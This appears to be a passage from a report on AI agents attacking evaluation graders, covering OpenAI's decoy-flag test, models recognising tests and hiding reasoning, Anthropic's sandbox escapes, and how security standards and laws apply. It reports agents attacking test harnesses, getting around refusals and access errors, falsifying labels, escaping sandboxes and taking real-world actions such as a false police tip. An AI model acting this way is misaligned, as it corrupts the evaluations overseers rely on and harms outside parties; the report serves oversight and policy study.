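Even a hundredfold drop leaves a large lab with a problem. If half of all agents would attack under the generic prompt, 0.5% would still attack with product instructions, or 100 agents out of 20,000. In July, one agent's discovery was often enough for an attack to spread, because the agent could post the method for others to use.

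The finding also has limited value for graders in training and capability tests, where models often run without product instructions. A lab could add the instructions to training, but models might then learn to respect boundaries only when given them. Engineers would have to test for that by removing the instructions.

OpenAI's products can also use *auto-review*, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI chose these runs knowing what had happened in them, so the results are weaker evidence of how well auto-review would catch other kinds of attack.

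### A decoy answer in the test harness

To test whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour, OpenAI added a decoy flag to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It placed the decoy in a service that was part of the test harness, outside the target the agent was supposed to attack. Reaching the decoy took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier tasks, so an agent that kept failing at its real task could get a flag more easily by attacking the harness.

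At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none. Astra solved the real task in only 1.3% of runs, so having an easy honest alternative doesn't explain why it left the decoy alone. Both models ran without the product safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training tasks, but says it did not build any of those tasks to imitate this test. It wanted to see whether the training would carry over. The result is encouraging evidence that it did, at least for this kind of infrastructure.

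If no attacks occur in $n$ independent test runs, the true attack rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, or about 1% for 300 runs. OpenAI has not published the number of runs.

The decoy result is also one of Astra's best. On other tests the improvement was smaller:

| Behaviour in a test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
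| Looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The 19% in the third row matters for grading systems because an agent that tried to open a protected grader would normally get an access error. Apollo Research ran the data-label test 10,000 times on Astra but only 100 times on Sol.

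#### Whether Astra recognised the test

The main objection to the decoy result is that Astra may have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. OpenAI's monitors found that both models often reasoned about how the decoy test worked or how OpenAI would grade it. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the decoy had been set up, yet attacked it in more than half of its runs. Recognising a decoy therefore does not always stop a model from attacking it, but Astra might respond differently from Sol.

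Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

Astra may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Transformer reports that only Astra succeeded in a test where researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else. Searching Astra's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test could therefore miss some cases.

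A simulation based on ordinary work provides some evidence against the objection that Astra's improvement over Sol is explained by awareness of being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and had both models continue them. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a fall of 53%. If awareness explained the improvement, the gap should have shrunk on tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, but the fall there was about 57%. Unspoken awareness could still have affected the result. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

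Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra often suspected that the internet might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed. UK AISI was running further experiments on this, and noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. An agent that behaves well only when it believes a system is real is still a risk to a grader, because it can mistake a real system for a simulated one.

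OpenAI added several of these caveats to the system card six days after release. The card now states that a rate of zero on two planted services does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. A more demanding test would vary the decoys, hide some in routine work and measure whether the rate changes as the decoys become harder to recognise.

OpenAI used other measures besides the decoy test to protect its own systems. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it encrypts Astra's stored weights, monitors Astra's runs and requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

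### Anthropic's reviews

Anthropic found that its own models had also escaped their test environments. In a review of 141,006 runs, it identified three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs, and traced them to a misconfigured partner environment. The rate could be much higher among runs with internet access, because an agent without it cannot reach outside systems. A count of the runs with access would make the risk easier to judge.

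A wrong setting is easier to prevent than the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. Amazon checks the actual network limits from inside each grading container to catch such mistakes before a run counts.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its hacking tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to add malicious code to an open-source project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. After these tests and another incident, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

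On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases from its evaluations and internal use in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

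Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders more reliably than an instruction to the model, but it makes tests less realistic for agents that will use the live web after release. Saved copies of websites could replace some of the lost access, but they cannot fully reproduce tasks such as placing an order or checking information that changes. For those tasks, a lab would need to build a working imitation of the site.

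### Standards that protect weights

The standards and laws most relevant to these companies were written to address other dangers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers that a lab can withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states' highest-priority operations at level 5. The levels measure protection against theft of a model's weights.

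Some defences against weight theft, including limits on staff access and careful logging, also protect graders. Others, such as limits on how much data can leave a cluster, are less useful. These may stop a thief from taking a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, but a flag or an altered score takes up a few bytes and may never need to leave the cluster. A lab could therefore reach a high RAND security level and still leave an agent able to edit its own grade.

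The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures focus on unreleased model weights and access to them. They also treat models as possible insiders that might steal their own weights or commit sabotage, and recommend sandboxes to guard against this. The code does not list graders among the assets to secure, but it separately requires rigorous evaluations, and a company whose agents had changed their scores would struggle to meet that requirement.

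California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The act also covers risks from models used only inside a company, including models that get around oversight. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

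An agent that deceived a grader could meet parts of that definition. The July agents tried to fool a judge during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and most false scores would fall far short of that threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the California law and the EU code. It names model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets but does not mention graders. For weights, it lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and constant monitoring. The same controls could be applied to answer keys and evaluation settings, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to this.

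The framework also states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound access by default. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28, two days after agents reached the internet through the package store. The statement may still have been accurate, since restricted access can allow some connections. But outsiders can learn little from such a general description about whether the control works.

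| Document | What its security rules mainly protect | How it could apply to graders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Weights, against theft | Some of the same access controls would help |
| EU code of practice | Unreleased weights and access to them | Evaluations must be rigorous; models may be insiders |
| California's law | Unreleased weights, against changes and transfer | Some deception of controls is reportable |
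| OpenAI's framework | Weights, training data and customer data | Sandboxing and rules on evading oversight |

Still, the regulations depend on graders. OpenAI uses evaluation results to help decide whether a model has reached a higher risk tier and needs more safeguards. An agent that changed those results, or deliberately performed badly, could make a dangerous model appear safe without changing its weights. The framework allows for some error by adding expert judgement and safety margins. It would be stronger if it also required proof that the grader and its records had not been tampered with.

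General security standards can cover graders, but whether they do is largely up to the lab. OpenAI says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard under which a company identifies its information assets and manages the risks to them. A lab can include graders among those assets and have auditors check the controls.

### California's lawsuit and the EU inquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The warnings of May and June will probably matter to that argument, since staff had seen agents reach the internet and use the package store to communicate. OpenAI can point out that the July agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. These positions are compatible, because a company can foresee that agents will attack a service without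 knowing which flaw they will use.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These subjects are closer to grading infrastructure than the security lists in the code of practice are.

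By December 6, the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to the July attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the act's reach. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this exclusion fits most of the agents in the attack well, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and were taking part in an internal test.

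The case for applying the act is stronger for the remaining agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did act on real systems, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, not a sandbox that failed. The Commission could instead argue that a company that sells powerful models must manage their risks throughout development, as the code of practice expects.

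If the exclusion applies to internal tests, the EU will have little direct power over the systems in which agents are most likely to encounter a grader. It could still examine the scores a company uses to justify releasing a model. California's law, by contrast, expressly covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risks.
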